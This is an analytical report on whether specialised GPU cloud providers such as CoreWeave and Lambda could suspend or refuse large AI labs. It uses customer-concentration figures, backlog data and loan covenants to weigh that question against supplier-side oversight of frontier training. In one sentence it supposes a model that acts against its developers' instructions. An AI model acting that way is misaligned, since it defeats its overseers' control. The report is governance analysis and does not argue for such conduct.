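# Whether specialised GPU clouds could refuse the large AI labs they depend on

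## What neoclouds sell and what refusing a customer would mean

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips and the data centres that house them. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many calculations in parallel, and Nvidia makes most of them. Companies that develop AI models, often called labs, rent the chips for training runs and inference. A training run is the long computation, often on many thousands of chips at once, that produces or improves a model. Inference is running a finished model to answer its users.

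A training run stops if its machines lose power or the lab loses access to them, so a neocloud can physically halt some of the most advanced AI development in the world. But it also earns much of its revenue from the few companies whose work it would halt, and it has often borrowed against its contracts with them. Whether such suppliers might slow or stop dangerous AI development depends on whether they could refuse a major customer, and whether they would.

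### How neoclouds differ from hyperscalers

Hyperscalers are very large general cloud or internet companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Neoclouds compete with the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, as Gerut (2026) notes in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*. Hyperscalers also sell software, advertising or consumer goods, while a neocloud earns its income by renting out computing power for AI.

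Hyperscalers and neoclouds also fund their data centres differently. Hyperscalers can draw on cash from their other operations. Neoclouds buy the same chips and electricity with money from lenders and, more recently, from their own customers, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) points out in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*. A neocloud that lost one AI lab might have trouble paying its interest, whereas a hyperscaler would still have its other income.

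Neoclouds and hyperscalers also trade with each other. In its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave names hyperscalers as its main competitors and says that several of them are also its customers.

### Four providers

CoreWeave, founded in 2017 and based in New Jersey, is the best documented of the neoclouds because its shares have traded on Nasdaq since March 2025. Nvidia owns close to 13% of it, according to Gerut. CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* for the first quarter of 2026 shows that the company also issued 9 million shares, worth $350 million, to an unnamed "strategic customer" as a contract incentive in March 2025, the month of CoreWeave's first contract with OpenAI.

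CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, but it made a net loss in each of those years. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $3.66 billion and lost $709 million, after interest costs of $846 million on debts of about $46.9 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. The industry measures physical size in electrical power, and by that measure CoreWeave grew from about 70 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 850 at the end of 2025. By June 2026, according to The Energy Mag, it had reached 1.5 gigawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. In *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders*, Intrator says nine of the ten leading model providers use CoreWeave.

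Nebius, based in Amsterdam, emerged in 2024 from the break-up of the Russian internet group Yandex. Its shares trade on Nasdaq, and *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as Europe's largest neocloud. One customer supplied 33% of its revenue in the September 2026 quarter, according to the analysis of company filings in *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

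Lambda is privately held, counts Nvidia among its shareholders, and plans to list in 2027. Twin brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban founded it in 2012 to do AI research, and it began renting out chips later. Its backlog of signed business rose from $15 billion in June 2026 to $50 billion in September, including $35 billion from a single contract with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. 金融界's *AI算力资本战再升级* (2026) reports that Lambda expected revenue of a little over $1.5 billion in 2026, which makes the Anthropic contract worth more than twenty times its expected revenue for the year.

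Crusoe, also private, began in 2018 by burning waste gas from oil fields to power cryptocurrency mining. In September 2026 it raised $3.9 billion at a $30.9 billion valuation from investors led by Atreides, Mubadala Capital and Valor (Dina, 2026, *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation*). Its customers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. It also has a five-year contract worth roughly $13 billion with the trading firm Jane Street, according to *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026), so AI labs are not the only buyers on this scale.

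Most of the evidence on how neoclouds depend on their customers comes from CoreWeave, with some from Nebius, because listed companies publish far more than private ones. It may not apply to Lambda or Crusoe, which are private.

### One deal from start to finish

Suppose a lab expects to need several thousand more chips for several years, starting next year. It first signs a master services agreement with the provider. This contract sets the terms that apply to every purchase, such as liability, permitted uses and the grounds on which either side may end the agreement. The lab then signs an order form, a shorter document that sets the quantities, dates and prices of one purchase. If the lab later wants more capacity, it signs another order form under the same agreement.

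Meta bought this way in September 2025, when it signed an order form under an existing master services agreement with CoreWeave. It committed to pay up to about $14.2 billion through December 2031, according to CoreWeave's annual filing, excerpted in *Wiki/Primary documents*. In such announcements, "up to" means the figure is a ceiling. Nvidia also bought this way that month. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes its order, placed under an April 2023 agreement, which has an initial value of $6.3 billion and covers whatever capacity CoreWeave fails to sell to others.

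Large orders are usually take-or-pay, meaning the customer pays for the reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. If the provider fails to make that capacity available, it may not be able to collect. CoreWeave also rents chips on demand, but 98% of its revenue in the September 2026 quarter came from customer commitments, according to Sean. Those commitments averaged about five years in length at the end of 2025.

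Once both sides have signed, the order enters the provider's backlog, which is contracted revenue that it has not yet earned. Accounting rules define a narrower figure, "remaining performance obligations", which appears in company filings. CoreWeave also publishes a wider one, "revenue backlog", which adds other amounts that it expects to earn under committed contracts. According to its results statement for the third quarter of 2025, both components of this backlog depend on CoreWeave delivering the service and keeping it available. At the end of 2025, remaining performance obligations were $60.7 billion and revenue backlog was $66.8 billion. By September 2026, revenue backlog had reached $132.5 billion, about ten times the revenue that the company expected for the year. A provider earns its backlog only if it keeps serving its customers, so the backlog is also roughly what it puts at risk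 by not serving them.

The provider now has a contract but must buy the chips and fit out the data centre before the rent comes in, so it borrows, typically with the chips and the contract as security. It may also ask the customer to pay in advance. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November 2026 results. Intrator told analysts that most of the company's capital for 2027 would come from customers' prepayments and from hardware partners such as Nvidia (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

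The provider hands over the machines once they work. The term of a CoreWeave contract generally starts on a fixed date or when the company delivers the agreed capacity. The lab often receives bare metal, meaning whole physical servers on which it runs its own software. Ordinary cloud services use a layer of software called a hypervisor to divide each machine among several users. CoreWeave leaves this layer out because it slows the chips down. The provider still looks after power, cooling, the network and repairs. It can cut the machines off, but it has a limited view of what runs on them.

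From then on the provider bills the lab, commonly every month, until the term ends. Meta's $14.2 billion, spread evenly from September 2025 to December 2031, would come to about $190 million a month. At the end of the term, either the lab renews or the provider looks for another customer for chips that are by then several years old.

### Direct customers and hyperscalers in between

In many of the largest deals, the lab itself signs the contract. OpenAI signed three agreements with CoreWeave in 2025, worth up to about $22.4 billion together, and CoreWeave (2025) said the last would power the training of OpenAI's most advanced next-generation models. Anthropic followed in April 2026 with a multiyear, multibillion-dollar deal for capacity to build and deploy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Meta is a hyperscaler by size, but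 it also counts as a lab when it trains its own models on rented chips.

In other deals, the neocloud leases its chips to a hyperscaler. Stanciuc reports, for example, that Lambda borrowed about $1 billion for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease. Microsoft can use such chips for its own products or resell the capacity to a lab. If it resells the capacity, the neocloud has no contract with the lab and may not know which lab it is. A suspension would affect Microsoft first, and Microsoft could move the lab's work to one of its own data centres. Refusal is therefore less likely to work than in a direct deal, even though the neocloud can shut off the chips in both cases.

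### Why anyone would ask a supplier to stop a run

Controls at the point of sale, the usual way to regulate dangerous products, suit AI models poorly because some of the feared harm could occur before a model is sold. A lab may use a new model internally as soon as it works, or thieves may copy its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. If the model can help users attack computer networks or make weapons, or if it acts against its developers' instructions, stopping the training run is safer than blocking the release.

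The lab is the obvious party to stop a dangerous training run. Asking the cloud provider to stop it makes sense when the lab disagrees about the danger or has a strong competitive motive to continue. The request could come from a government, an outside evaluator or the provider's own staff. Some proposals would make cloud providers intermediaries for regulators, because frontier training needs so much hardware that only a limited number of companies can host it.

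There are serious objections to giving suppliers this role. A company that runs data centres has no special skill in judging AI models, and a false alarm could cost both sides a great deal of money. A supplier could also abuse the power to stop a customer's work, especially if the two compete. These objections concern whether a neocloud should refuse. Whether it could refuse is a separate question, and it is hardest to answer when no court or government has ordered the supplier to act, because a binding order would leave it little choice, however much it depended on the customer.

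### From a question to a termination

A mild form of refusal is for the provider to ask what a planned run is for, what safety tests the lab has done, and what would make the lab pause. Asking costs the provider almost nothing unless the lab takes offence and places its next order elsewhere, but the lab can decline to answer.

A provider can also decline a new order while honouring existing ones. In a tight market this costs the provider little, because it can probably find another buyer. Intrator said in August 2026 that CoreWeave's near-term capacity "remains effectively sold out". The lab loses some room to grow, but its runs on capacity it already rents continue.

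A provider could also refuse a customer by declining to renew its contract, but this would be very slow. Meta's commitment to CoreWeave lasts until the end of 2031. A training run takes weeks or months, so a provider that waited for the contract to expire would almost always be acting years after the run it objected to had finished.

Suspension means temporarily cutting a customer's access while the contract stays in force. It can stop a training run, but it need not destroy the work, because labs save copies of a half-trained model at intervals and can resume from the latest one. The provider's chips stand idle in the meantime, because the contract still reserves them for the suspended customer. Even under take-or-pay terms, the customer may argue that it owes nothing for capacity it cannot use.

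Termination ends the contract, after which the provider can rent the capacity to someone else. It is the hardest step to reverse, and it removes all the customer's remaining payments from the provider's backlog. Although it is the most severe step for the lab, it may not always be the most expensive for the provider. If other buyers are waiting, a quick termination could cost less than a suspension that lasts for months and brings in no rent.

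### What a refusal needs in order to work

For a neocloud to halt a run that it judged dangerous, four conditions would have to hold at the same time:

1. The provider can bear the cost, including the lost revenue and the reaction of its lenders.
2. It has the right to act under its contract, or is willing to risk a lawsuit without one.
3. It knows of a reason to act, early enough for a suspension to matter.
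4. The lab cannot simply move the run to other machines.

Anthropic buys from CoreWeave and Lambda, and also from Nscale, a London-based neocloud, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*. OpenAI buys from both CoreWeave and Crusoe. A sold-out market makes it hard to find thousands of free chips at short notice, but a lab with several suppliers would still have reserved capacity elsewhere if one refused it, and could delay less urgent work to make room.

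A refusal requires all four conditions, so it is hard to tell why a neocloud has never cut off a large lab. It may be too dependent on the lab, lack the contractual right, have seen nothing to object to, or expect the lab to carry on elsewhere. The following sections examine the conditions in turn, starting with the provider's dependence on its customers.

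## Measuring how much a provider depends on a few customers

Customer concentration is the share of a company's revenue, backlog or unpaid invoices that comes from its few largest customers. The higher it is, the more a provider stands to lose by refusing one of them. Listed companies publish enough to estimate it, but their filings often leave out the customers' names. The estimate for the same company on the same date can also differ widely depending on whether it is based on revenue, backlog or unpaid invoices.

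### Reading the customer note

US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose each customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but it doesn't have to name them. CoreWeave's quarterly filings list these customers in a table headed "Significant Customers", in the notes to the accounts. Each row is a customer, labelled with a letter from A to D, and each column is a period. An asterisk marks a customer that fell below 10% in that period. CoreWeave reports its business as a single segment, so the percentages are shares of the whole company's revenue.

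CoreWeave got 30% of its revenue from Customer B and 24% from Customer A in the quarter to 30 September 2026, according to a table in the Form 10-Q it filed on 12 November. Sean calculates that these shares were about $1,098 million and $879 million out of $3,661 million. The other $1,684 million came from customers that each supplied less than 10%, so there must have been at least five of them. In the same quarter of 2025, one customer supplied 67% and no other reached 10%.

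The 10% line is only a disclosure rule, and in dollars it rises as the company grows. In the September 2026 quarter it was $366 million, almost as much as CoreWeave's adjusted operating income, a measure of profit before interest and some other costs. Equibles, a site that indexes company filings, gives that income as $379 million. A customer can therefore be missing from the table even though losing it would seriously hurt CoreWeave.

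A customer can also drop out of the table while spending more. Customer C supplied 10% of revenue in the June 2026 quarter, or about $258 million, and less than 10% in the September quarter. It could have increased its spending by 40% between the two quarters and still fallen below 10%.

CoreWeave's annual figures do give a name. Microsoft supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024 and 67% in 2025.

### Who the letters stand for

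The table lists Customer A at 67% in one column and 24% in another, but according to a footnote, the letters may stand for different customers than in a previous period. Sean therefore does not assume that the two figures refer to the same company, or that one large buyer has cut back.

The warning is right in general, but in 2026 Customers A and B were probably the same two companies all year, provided that a letter means one customer across all the columns of a single table. The September filing also covers the first nine months of the year, in which Customer A supplied 33% of $8,314 million, or about $2,744 million. Subtracting the $879 million from the September quarter leaves about $1,865 million for the first half. CoreWeave's filing for the March quarter lists customers at 45% and 20%, and the June filing lists 36%, 26% and 10%. Only the 45% and 36% customers together come to about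 the right amount ($935 million plus $927 million). For Customer B, the same calculation matches the 20% and 26% customers.

Customer A in 2025 must have been Microsoft. Customer A supplied 70% of revenue in the first nine months of the year, and Microsoft supplied 67% of revenue for the full year. If they were different customers, Microsoft could have supplied at most 30% of revenue up to September and all of it afterwards, which comes to about 51% of the year's total.

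The footnote's warning makes it less certain that Customer A in 2026 is still Microsoft, but the dollar amounts suggest that it is. Customer A paid about $915 million in the September quarter of 2025, then $935 million, $927 million and $879 million in the first three quarters of 2026. If Microsoft had left the top of the table, a customer of almost exactly the same size would have had to replace it. If Customer A is still Microsoft, it has barely cut its spending, and its share fell from 67% to 24% because CoreWeave's total revenue rose by 168%.

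Customer B is harder to identify. Its payments rose from about $416 million in the March quarter to $1,098 million in the September quarter. OpenAI's three contracts with CoreWeave, worth up to $22.4 billion, would bring in about $1.1 billion a quarter if spread evenly over five years. Meta's September 2025 order would bring in about $570 million a quarter if spread evenly until it ends in December 2031. OpenAI is therefore the better guess, but this is uncertain because the contracts did not all start together and Meta may have placed other orders.

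### Unpaid bills and backlog

Receivables are amounts a company has billed but not yet collected. According to CoreWeave's filing, Customers A, B and C owed 39%, 17% and 22% of its $2.1 billion in receivables at the end of March 2026. Customer C accounted for less than 10% of that quarter's revenue, or under $208 million, yet it owed about $466 million. CoreWeave invoices some customers before it delivers the service, which may explain the difference.

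Receivables show how much money a customer could withhold at once in a dispute. The three customers together owed CoreWeave about $1.65 billion, when it had $2.2 billion in unrestricted cash. However, withholding payment for services already used hurts a provider more than refusing to prepay for services the customer will not get, and the filing does not separate the two kinds of receivables.

Receivables also change quickly, so one quarter's figure is a poor guide to what a customer will owe when a dispute begins. At the end of 2025, Customer A owed about $2.2 billion, 68% of the total. Three months later it owed about $830 million.

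A provider's dependence on its largest customer can differ between backlog and revenue. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), managers said that the largest customer's share of backlog had fallen from about 85% at the start of the year to about 50% in the second quarter and about 35% in the third. But one customer supplied 67% of third-quarter revenue.

Both figures were correct. Microsoft was using most of the machines CoreWeave had already installed, while OpenAI and Meta had signed up for machines that were still to come. Microsoft was by far the largest customer by revenue, but the largest by backlog was probably OpenAI. Backlog was about $55.6 billion at the time, and 35% of that is $19.5 billion, which is more than Meta's entire $14.2 billion order.

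Backlog turned out to be the better predictor of revenue a year ahead. By September 2026 the largest customer's share of revenue had fallen to 30%, close to the 35% predicted from the backlog. This is only one case, and because disclosing such a figure is optional, a company is more likely to do so when the figure looks good.

CoreWeave's backlog has since more than doubled. It was $104 billion in June 2026, according to Gerut, and $132.5 billion in September. Only part of the split by customer is known. OpenAI's three 2025 contracts could make up at most 17% of the September total, and Meta's 2025 order at most 11%. These percentages use the contracts' maximum values, some of which CoreWeave has already earned, and exclude anything either company has ordered since. Reports of Anthropic's April 2026 contract describe it only as a multibillion-dollar deal.

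The quarterly filing does show when CoreWeave expects to earn its remaining performance obligations, the narrower accounting version of backlog. These came to $98.8 billion at the end of March 2026, of which CoreWeave expected to earn 36% within two years, 39% in the next two, and the rest in the three after that. A customer with a large share of backlog may therefore matter far more to CoreWeave's income in 2029 than in the next quarter, when the effects of a suspension would first appear.

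### One number for concentration

The largest customer's share is easy to read, but it ignores the others. A company with customers at 30% and 24% is more exposed than one with a single customer at 30% and hundreds of small ones. Economists often combine the shares by squaring each one and adding up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, H, is the sum of the squares of each customer's share of revenue, with shares written as fractions. It is 1 when there is only one customer and approaches 0 when there are many small ones. Competition authorities use the same index for the companies in a market. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same concentration. For example, four customers with 25% each give H = 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

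CoreWeave's filings leave out the smaller shares, so H can only be narrowed to a range. In the September 2025 quarter, the 67% customer contributes 0.67², or 0.449. The remaining 33% would add almost nothing if it came from many tiny customers. It would add the most, 0.031, if it came from as few customers as possible: three with just under 10% each and one with about 3%. H was therefore between 0.45 and 0.48, equivalent to about two equal-sized customers.

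In the September 2026 quarter, the two listed customers contributed 0.30² + 0.24², or 0.148, to H. The remaining 46% added between almost nothing and 0.044, the most possible if four customers were just under 10% each and one was about 6%. H was therefore between 0.15 and 0.19, equivalent to between five and seven equal-sized customers. The same calculation for other quarters shows how steadily H fell. CoreWeave does not publish H, so all the values are calculated from the rounded percentages in its filings.

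| Quarter to | Customers at 10% or more | H | Equal-sized customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 72% | 0.52–0.54 | 1.8–1.9 |
| September 2025 | 67% | 0.45–0.48 | 2.1–2.2 |
| March 2026 | 45%, 20% | 0.24–0.28 | 3.6–4.1 |
| June 2026 | 36%, 26%, 10% | 0.21–0.23 | 4.3–4.8 |
| September 2026 | 30%, 24% | 0.15–0.19 | 5.2–6.8 |

CoreWeave's revenue has clearly become less concentrated, mainly because existing customers spent more. Its revenue rose by about $2.3 billion between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026, and the company attributes about 90% of the increase to existing customers. Customer B accounts for 42% to 48% of the increase, depending on its exact share of revenue in 2025, which was below 10%. Customer A's payments fell slightly, if it was the same company in both years. The other customers supplied the rest of the increase, and their combined payments grew about four- or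 fivefold.

Roughly half of the growth came from a second very large buyer joining the first, and the other half from a broader group. Only growth from the broader group reduces the number of customers that CoreWeave would struggle to refuse. CoreWeave used to have one customer it could not easily do without, and now it probably has two.

The index will probably fall further. CoreWeave expects revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026, which leaves $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion for the last quarter. If Customer A keeps paying about $880 million a quarter, its share of that quarter's revenue will drop to around 18%. CoreWeave would then lose a smaller fraction of its revenue by cutting that customer off, but the same number of dollars, while its costs and debts have grown. A lower share would not necessarily make it more willing to refuse.

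### Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe

Nebius also lists customers that supply 10% or more of its revenue. Its largest supplied 33% in the September 2026 quarter, a slightly bigger share than CoreWeave's largest. That figure alone gives only a rough idea of H, which would be about 0.11 if all the other customers were tiny and about 0.33 if two more were as large as the first. This range is equivalent to between three and nine equal-sized customers. The 33% customer is not named, but it might be Microsoft or Meta, since Nebius has large contracts with both.

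Lambda's reported figures are for backlog rather than revenue. Anthropic's contract makes up $35 billion of the $50 billion backlog, or 70%. Applying the formula to these figures gives an H of between 0.49 and 0.58, equivalent to about two equal-sized customers. Lambda became this dependent within about three months, as its backlog more than tripled. Its concentration rose in the same year that CoreWeave's fell, so not every neocloud is diversifying.

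Anthropic's share of Lambda's current revenue could be much smaller, because the contract is too recent to have contributed much. If Lambda refused Anthropic today, it would therefore lose mostly future income.

Crusoe's dependence is the hardest to measure. Its contract with Jane Street would bring in about $2.6 billion a year if spread evenly. Calculating the contract's share of Crusoe's business would require the company's total revenue or backlog over the same period. The names of its other large customers show that it sells to both labs and hyperscalers, but not how much each pays.

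A listing in the United States would make it easier to measure customer dependence at both companies. Before a company sells shares to the public there, it has to publish a registration statement with audited accounts, which normally include the note on customers above 10% of revenue. CoreWeave's example suggests that some of Lambda's largest customers are likely to remain unnamed even after its planned listing in 2027.

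### Whether the customers are AI labs

Microsoft, a hyperscaler, provided about two thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024 and 2025, so the common claim that neoclouds depend on a few AI labs was wrong for CoreWeave, at least as a description of who paid it. Established companies were also prominent in its backlog. Alpha Spread, an investment research site, summarises CoreWeave's managers as saying in November 2025 that more than 60% of the backlog came from investment-grade customers, which are companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. OpenAI had no such rating at the time, so it and every other start-up had to fit into the remaining share of less than 40%. Meta complicates the count because it can be both a hyperscaler and a lab.

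Some of the money hyperscalers pay CoreWeave also comes indirectly from labs. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, and CNBC reported in June 2023 that Microsoft had signed its contract with CoreWeave so that OpenAI would have enough computing power. OpenAI didn't sign its own contract with CoreWeave until March 2025, so its work probably accounted for part of what Microsoft bought in the meantime. The size of that part is unclear because the customer table lists only who pays CoreWeave.

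Two customers in the table may represent demand from one lab, in which case the table understates CoreWeave's dependence. If Customer A is Microsoft, Customer B is OpenAI, and Microsoft uses all of its CoreWeave capacity to serve OpenAI, then OpenAI would account, directly or indirectly, for 54% of CoreWeave's revenue in the September 2026 quarter. That share is an upper limit, because Microsoft surely uses some of the capacity for other purposes. At that limit, H would be between 0.29 and 0.34, equivalent to about three equal-sized customers instead of five to seven.

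Even so, 54% would overstate OpenAI's power over CoreWeave. Microsoft owes CoreWeave what it has promised to pay whether or not OpenAI keeps using the chips, so OpenAI could not take that revenue away by moving its work elsewhere. CoreWeave could lose the revenue by cutting off the chips Microsoft rents, but its dispute would then be with Microsoft.

Labs have nevertheless become more important as direct customers. OpenAI and Anthropic now sign their own contracts with CoreWeave, and Anthropic's contract dominates Lambda's backlog. The claim that neoclouds depend on a few labs describes Lambda's future income well. It described CoreWeave poorly in 2025, but may become more accurate as CoreWeave delivers the capacity that labs have ordered.

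## Tracing the loans and advances tied to customer contracts

A neocloud that cuts off a customer may lose that customer's payments, and if it has borrowed against the contract, the lenders may also be able to demand early repayment. A default on one loan can give other lenders the same right. Listed companies in the US have to file their important contracts, including loan agreements, so outsiders can work out some of what would happen to CoreWeave if it suspended service to a large lab.

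### How a delayed draw term loan works

CoreWeave finances many of its largest customer contracts with delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), which the borrower draws in stages as it installs equipment. One of them, the $8.5 billion DDTL 4.0, dates from March 2026.

The borrower is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, a subsidiary that exists only for this project. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), the loan mainly pays for the chips and other equipment needed to perform a customer contract. The lenders have a claim on nearly all the subsidiary's assets and all its shares.

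TheEnergyMag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi* (2026) explains that CoreWeave's lenders release the money only once the machines are on their way to working in a functioning data centre, for a customer who accepts them, rather than as soon as CoreWeave orders the chips. The article contrasts this with earlier loans to bitcoin miners, where lenders relied on the mining machines. In 2022 those machines lost resale value and earned less at the same time. A customer contract protects lenders from that kind of fall, as long as the customer keeps paying.

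A DDTL rarely covers the whole cost of the equipment, so the parent company has to fund the rest. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that the loans covered 60% to 90% of the cost.

Once the machines are running, the customer's payments go into an account belonging to the subsidiary. The subsidiary pays its lenders from this account, and the parent can receive only what is left. DDTL 4.0 also requires a cash reserve that covers roughly three months of loan payments and running costs.

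Lenders use the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash available for loan payments divided by the payments due, to check whether the contract brings in enough money. DDTL 4.0 requires a ratio of at least 1.15 from mid-2027. At that level, the subsidiary's available cash could fall by 13% and still cover the payments. CoreWeave agreed to 1.35 for DDTL 5.0, which allows a 26% fall.

DDTL 4.0 is also non-recourse, so its lenders generally cannot pursue the parent if the subsidiary fails to pay. The exception is a limited guarantee covering specified "bad acts", which in similar loans usually include fraud and misuse of funds. If this guarantee also covers wilful misconduct, lenders could argue that deliberately breaking the customer's contract makes the parent liable.

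### Seven loans and their customers

CoreWeave had seven DDTLs by September 2026. The table takes effective rates and maturities from CoreWeave's filing for March 2026, and September balances from figures compiled by Cape Fear Advisors. An effective rate includes fees as well as interest. For the two newest loans, the table gives the margin over SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars.

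| Loan | Signed | Maximum size | Cost | Matures | Owed, September 2026 | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | July 2023 | $2.3bn | 15% | March 2028 | $1.1bn | Not named |
| DDTL 2.0 | May 2024 | $7.5bn | 11% | August 2030 | $2.8bn | Not named |
| DDTL 2.1 | September 2025 | $3.0bn | 9% | March 2031 | $2.5bn | Not named |
| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | $2.6bn | 9% | August 2030 | $2.3bn | OpenAI |
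| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | $8.5bn | 7% | March 2032 | $4.6bn | Meta, reportedly |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | $3.1bn | SOFR + 4.5% | – | $2.7bn | Two, not named |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | $2.6bn | SOFR + 5.5% | September 2031 | $1.6bn | Anthropic and two trading firms, reportedly |

Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) names Meta as the customer and puts the contracts behind the loan at $19 billion or more. Meta's September 2025 order was worth at most $14.2 billion, so Meta must have ordered more. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) names Jane Street and Hudson River Trading as the trading firms behind DDTL 5.5.

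The loans also have different lenders. Funds managed by the investment firm Blackstone led DDTL 2.0, with Magnetar as co-lead investor, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $7.5 Billion Debt Financing Facility* (2024). DDTL 5.0 was the first that CoreWeave syndicated publicly to a broad group of investors. A provider that needed its lenders' permission to drop a customer could probably persuade two banks more easily than dozens of funds.

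### How much of the lower rate comes from the customer

The effective rate fell from 15% on DDTL 1.0 to 7% on DDTL 4.0. If customers' credit explains much of that fall, lenders are relying heavily on particular companies' promises to pay, and a provider that cuts off one of those companies removes the backing that made its loan cheap.

DDTL 2.0 allows a fairly clean comparison because it contains loans tied to contracts with both investment-grade customers and riskier ones. The riskier loans cost 13 percentage points over SOFR, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and finance only 60% of the equipment, against 90% for the investment-grade loans. The effective rate on the whole facility was 11%, so the investment-grade loans must have cost at least two points less than the riskier ones. Both kinds of loan had the same lenders and borrower, so the customer is the most likely reason for the difference.

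Lenders also charged CoreWeave more for DDTL 3.0, which serves OpenAI, than for DDTL 4.0, which serves Meta. DDTL 3.0 costs 4 percentage points over SOFR, according to CoreWeave, while the floating-rate part of DDTL 4.0 costs 2.25. MUFG and Morgan Stanley led both loans, and DDTL 4.0 was cheaper even though it lacks a full parent guarantee. It also received A3 and A (low) ratings, the first investment-grade ratings for a loan of this kind, as the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes.

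Even if lenders became more comfortable with chip-backed loans in the eight months between OpenAI's loan and Meta's, that cannot explain why Meta's was so cheap. DDTL 5.0 came only two months after Meta's loan, DDTL 4.0, but it was rated below investment grade and cost 4.5 points over SOFR, more than OpenAI's loan. DDTL 5.5 cost even more, though probably in part because its contracts were shorter.

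However, most of the fall in the effective rate happened before Meta's loan. The rate had already dropped six points by DDTL 3.0, even though OpenAI had no investment-grade rating. CoreWeave signed DDTL 1.0 in 2023, when its annual revenue was only $229 million and lenders had little experience of GPUs as security. A reasonable guess is that Meta's credit accounts for about two of the eight points, and that CoreWeave's growth and its lenders' experience account for most of the rest. This split is uncertain because nobody outside the deal knows how creditworthy the customers behind DDTL 1.0 were.

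### The loan behind OpenAI's contract

CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) changes the terms of DDTL 3.0. It covers the master services agreement that CoreWeave and OpenAI signed on 7 March 2025 only as it relates to an order form called "Phoenix 1" and certain later orders. CoreWeave has transferred Phoenix 1 to one of the two subsidiaries that took out the loan. Suspending OpenAI's service under this order would therefore directly affect a subsidiary whose main purpose is to collect OpenAI's money and repay lenders.

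The agreement bars the borrowers from changing an important term of the customer contract in a way that is material and harmful to the lenders. A change that is material but not harmful requires the consent of Morgan Stanley or MUFG, as long as the bank has kept more than half of its original share of the loan. The bank may not unreasonably withhold its consent.

If CoreWeave and OpenAI agreed to pause a training run and postpone the payments, they would probably need the banks' consent because they would be changing the contract. But CoreWeave might be able to suspend OpenAI's service without asking the banks first if the contract already gives it that right, since using the right doesn't change the terms.

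It would still have to satisfy a monthly test called the contract realization ratio:

ratio = (amounts billed or received + cash added by the parent) ÷ payments projected under the contract

Each part of the ratio covers three months, and the ratio must be at least 0.85, so CoreWeave can lose up to 15% of three months' bills without a breach. If projected payments are even from month to month and CoreWeave cannot bill OpenAI during a suspension, it could suspend the whole order for about two weeks, or half the order for about four, before breaching the limit. If it could keep billing, the ratio would not fall.

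The parent has a cure right, which lets it repair a failed test by putting cash into the subsidiary. After a one-month suspension, it would need to add about 55% of a month's projected payments. Until 28 October 2026 it could do this without limit, but since then it has been able to rely on cures for no more than three months in a row. An open-ended suspension would therefore cause a breach in about the fourth month, unless the lenders agreed to wait.

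The loan also requires $100 million to be kept in cash until August 2027. The repayment schedule is confidential, but if the full $2.6 billion were repaid evenly from April 2026 to August 2030, principal and interest would come to nearly $70 million a month. The reserve would then cover about six weeks of payments.

OpenAI may also have unusually long to pay. The agreement calculates the ratio "on a net 360 basis", comparing bills from months 1 to 3 with cash expected in months 13 to 15. "Net 360" ordinarily means that a bill is due after 360 days, and the loan's debt service coverage test starts only in October 2027, which fits that reading. If that reading is right, OpenAI could owe CoreWeave for most of a year's service under this order when a dispute began, and could threaten to withhold the full amount.

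CoreWeave has redacted some of the most relevant terms. The redactions cover what the borrower must certify about the "Terms & Conditions" in the latest amendment to Phoenix 1 before drawing more money, and two events related to those terms that must be reported to lenders. The same document requires monthly construction updates until May 2026, so the redacted terms may concern OpenAI's rights if CoreWeave delivers late. They could also cover other failures to provide service, including a suspension.

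### What a default would allow lenders to do

An event of default is something listed in a loan agreement that lets lenders demand early repayment or seize the collateral. The amendment to DDTL 3.0 does not repeat the list of these events in the original July 2025 agreement. According to CoreWeave's summaries of DDTL 4.0 and 5.0, both loans treat certain adverse events involving important contracts as events of default. The summaries do not define those adverse events, but terminating the main customer's contract would probably be one.

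Even if DDTL 3.0 had no such clause, terminating OpenAI's order would stop new bills and soon push the contract realization ratio below 0.85. Finding another customer for the same chips might not help, because the ratio counts money from OpenAI's contract. A replacement would probably need the lenders' approval.

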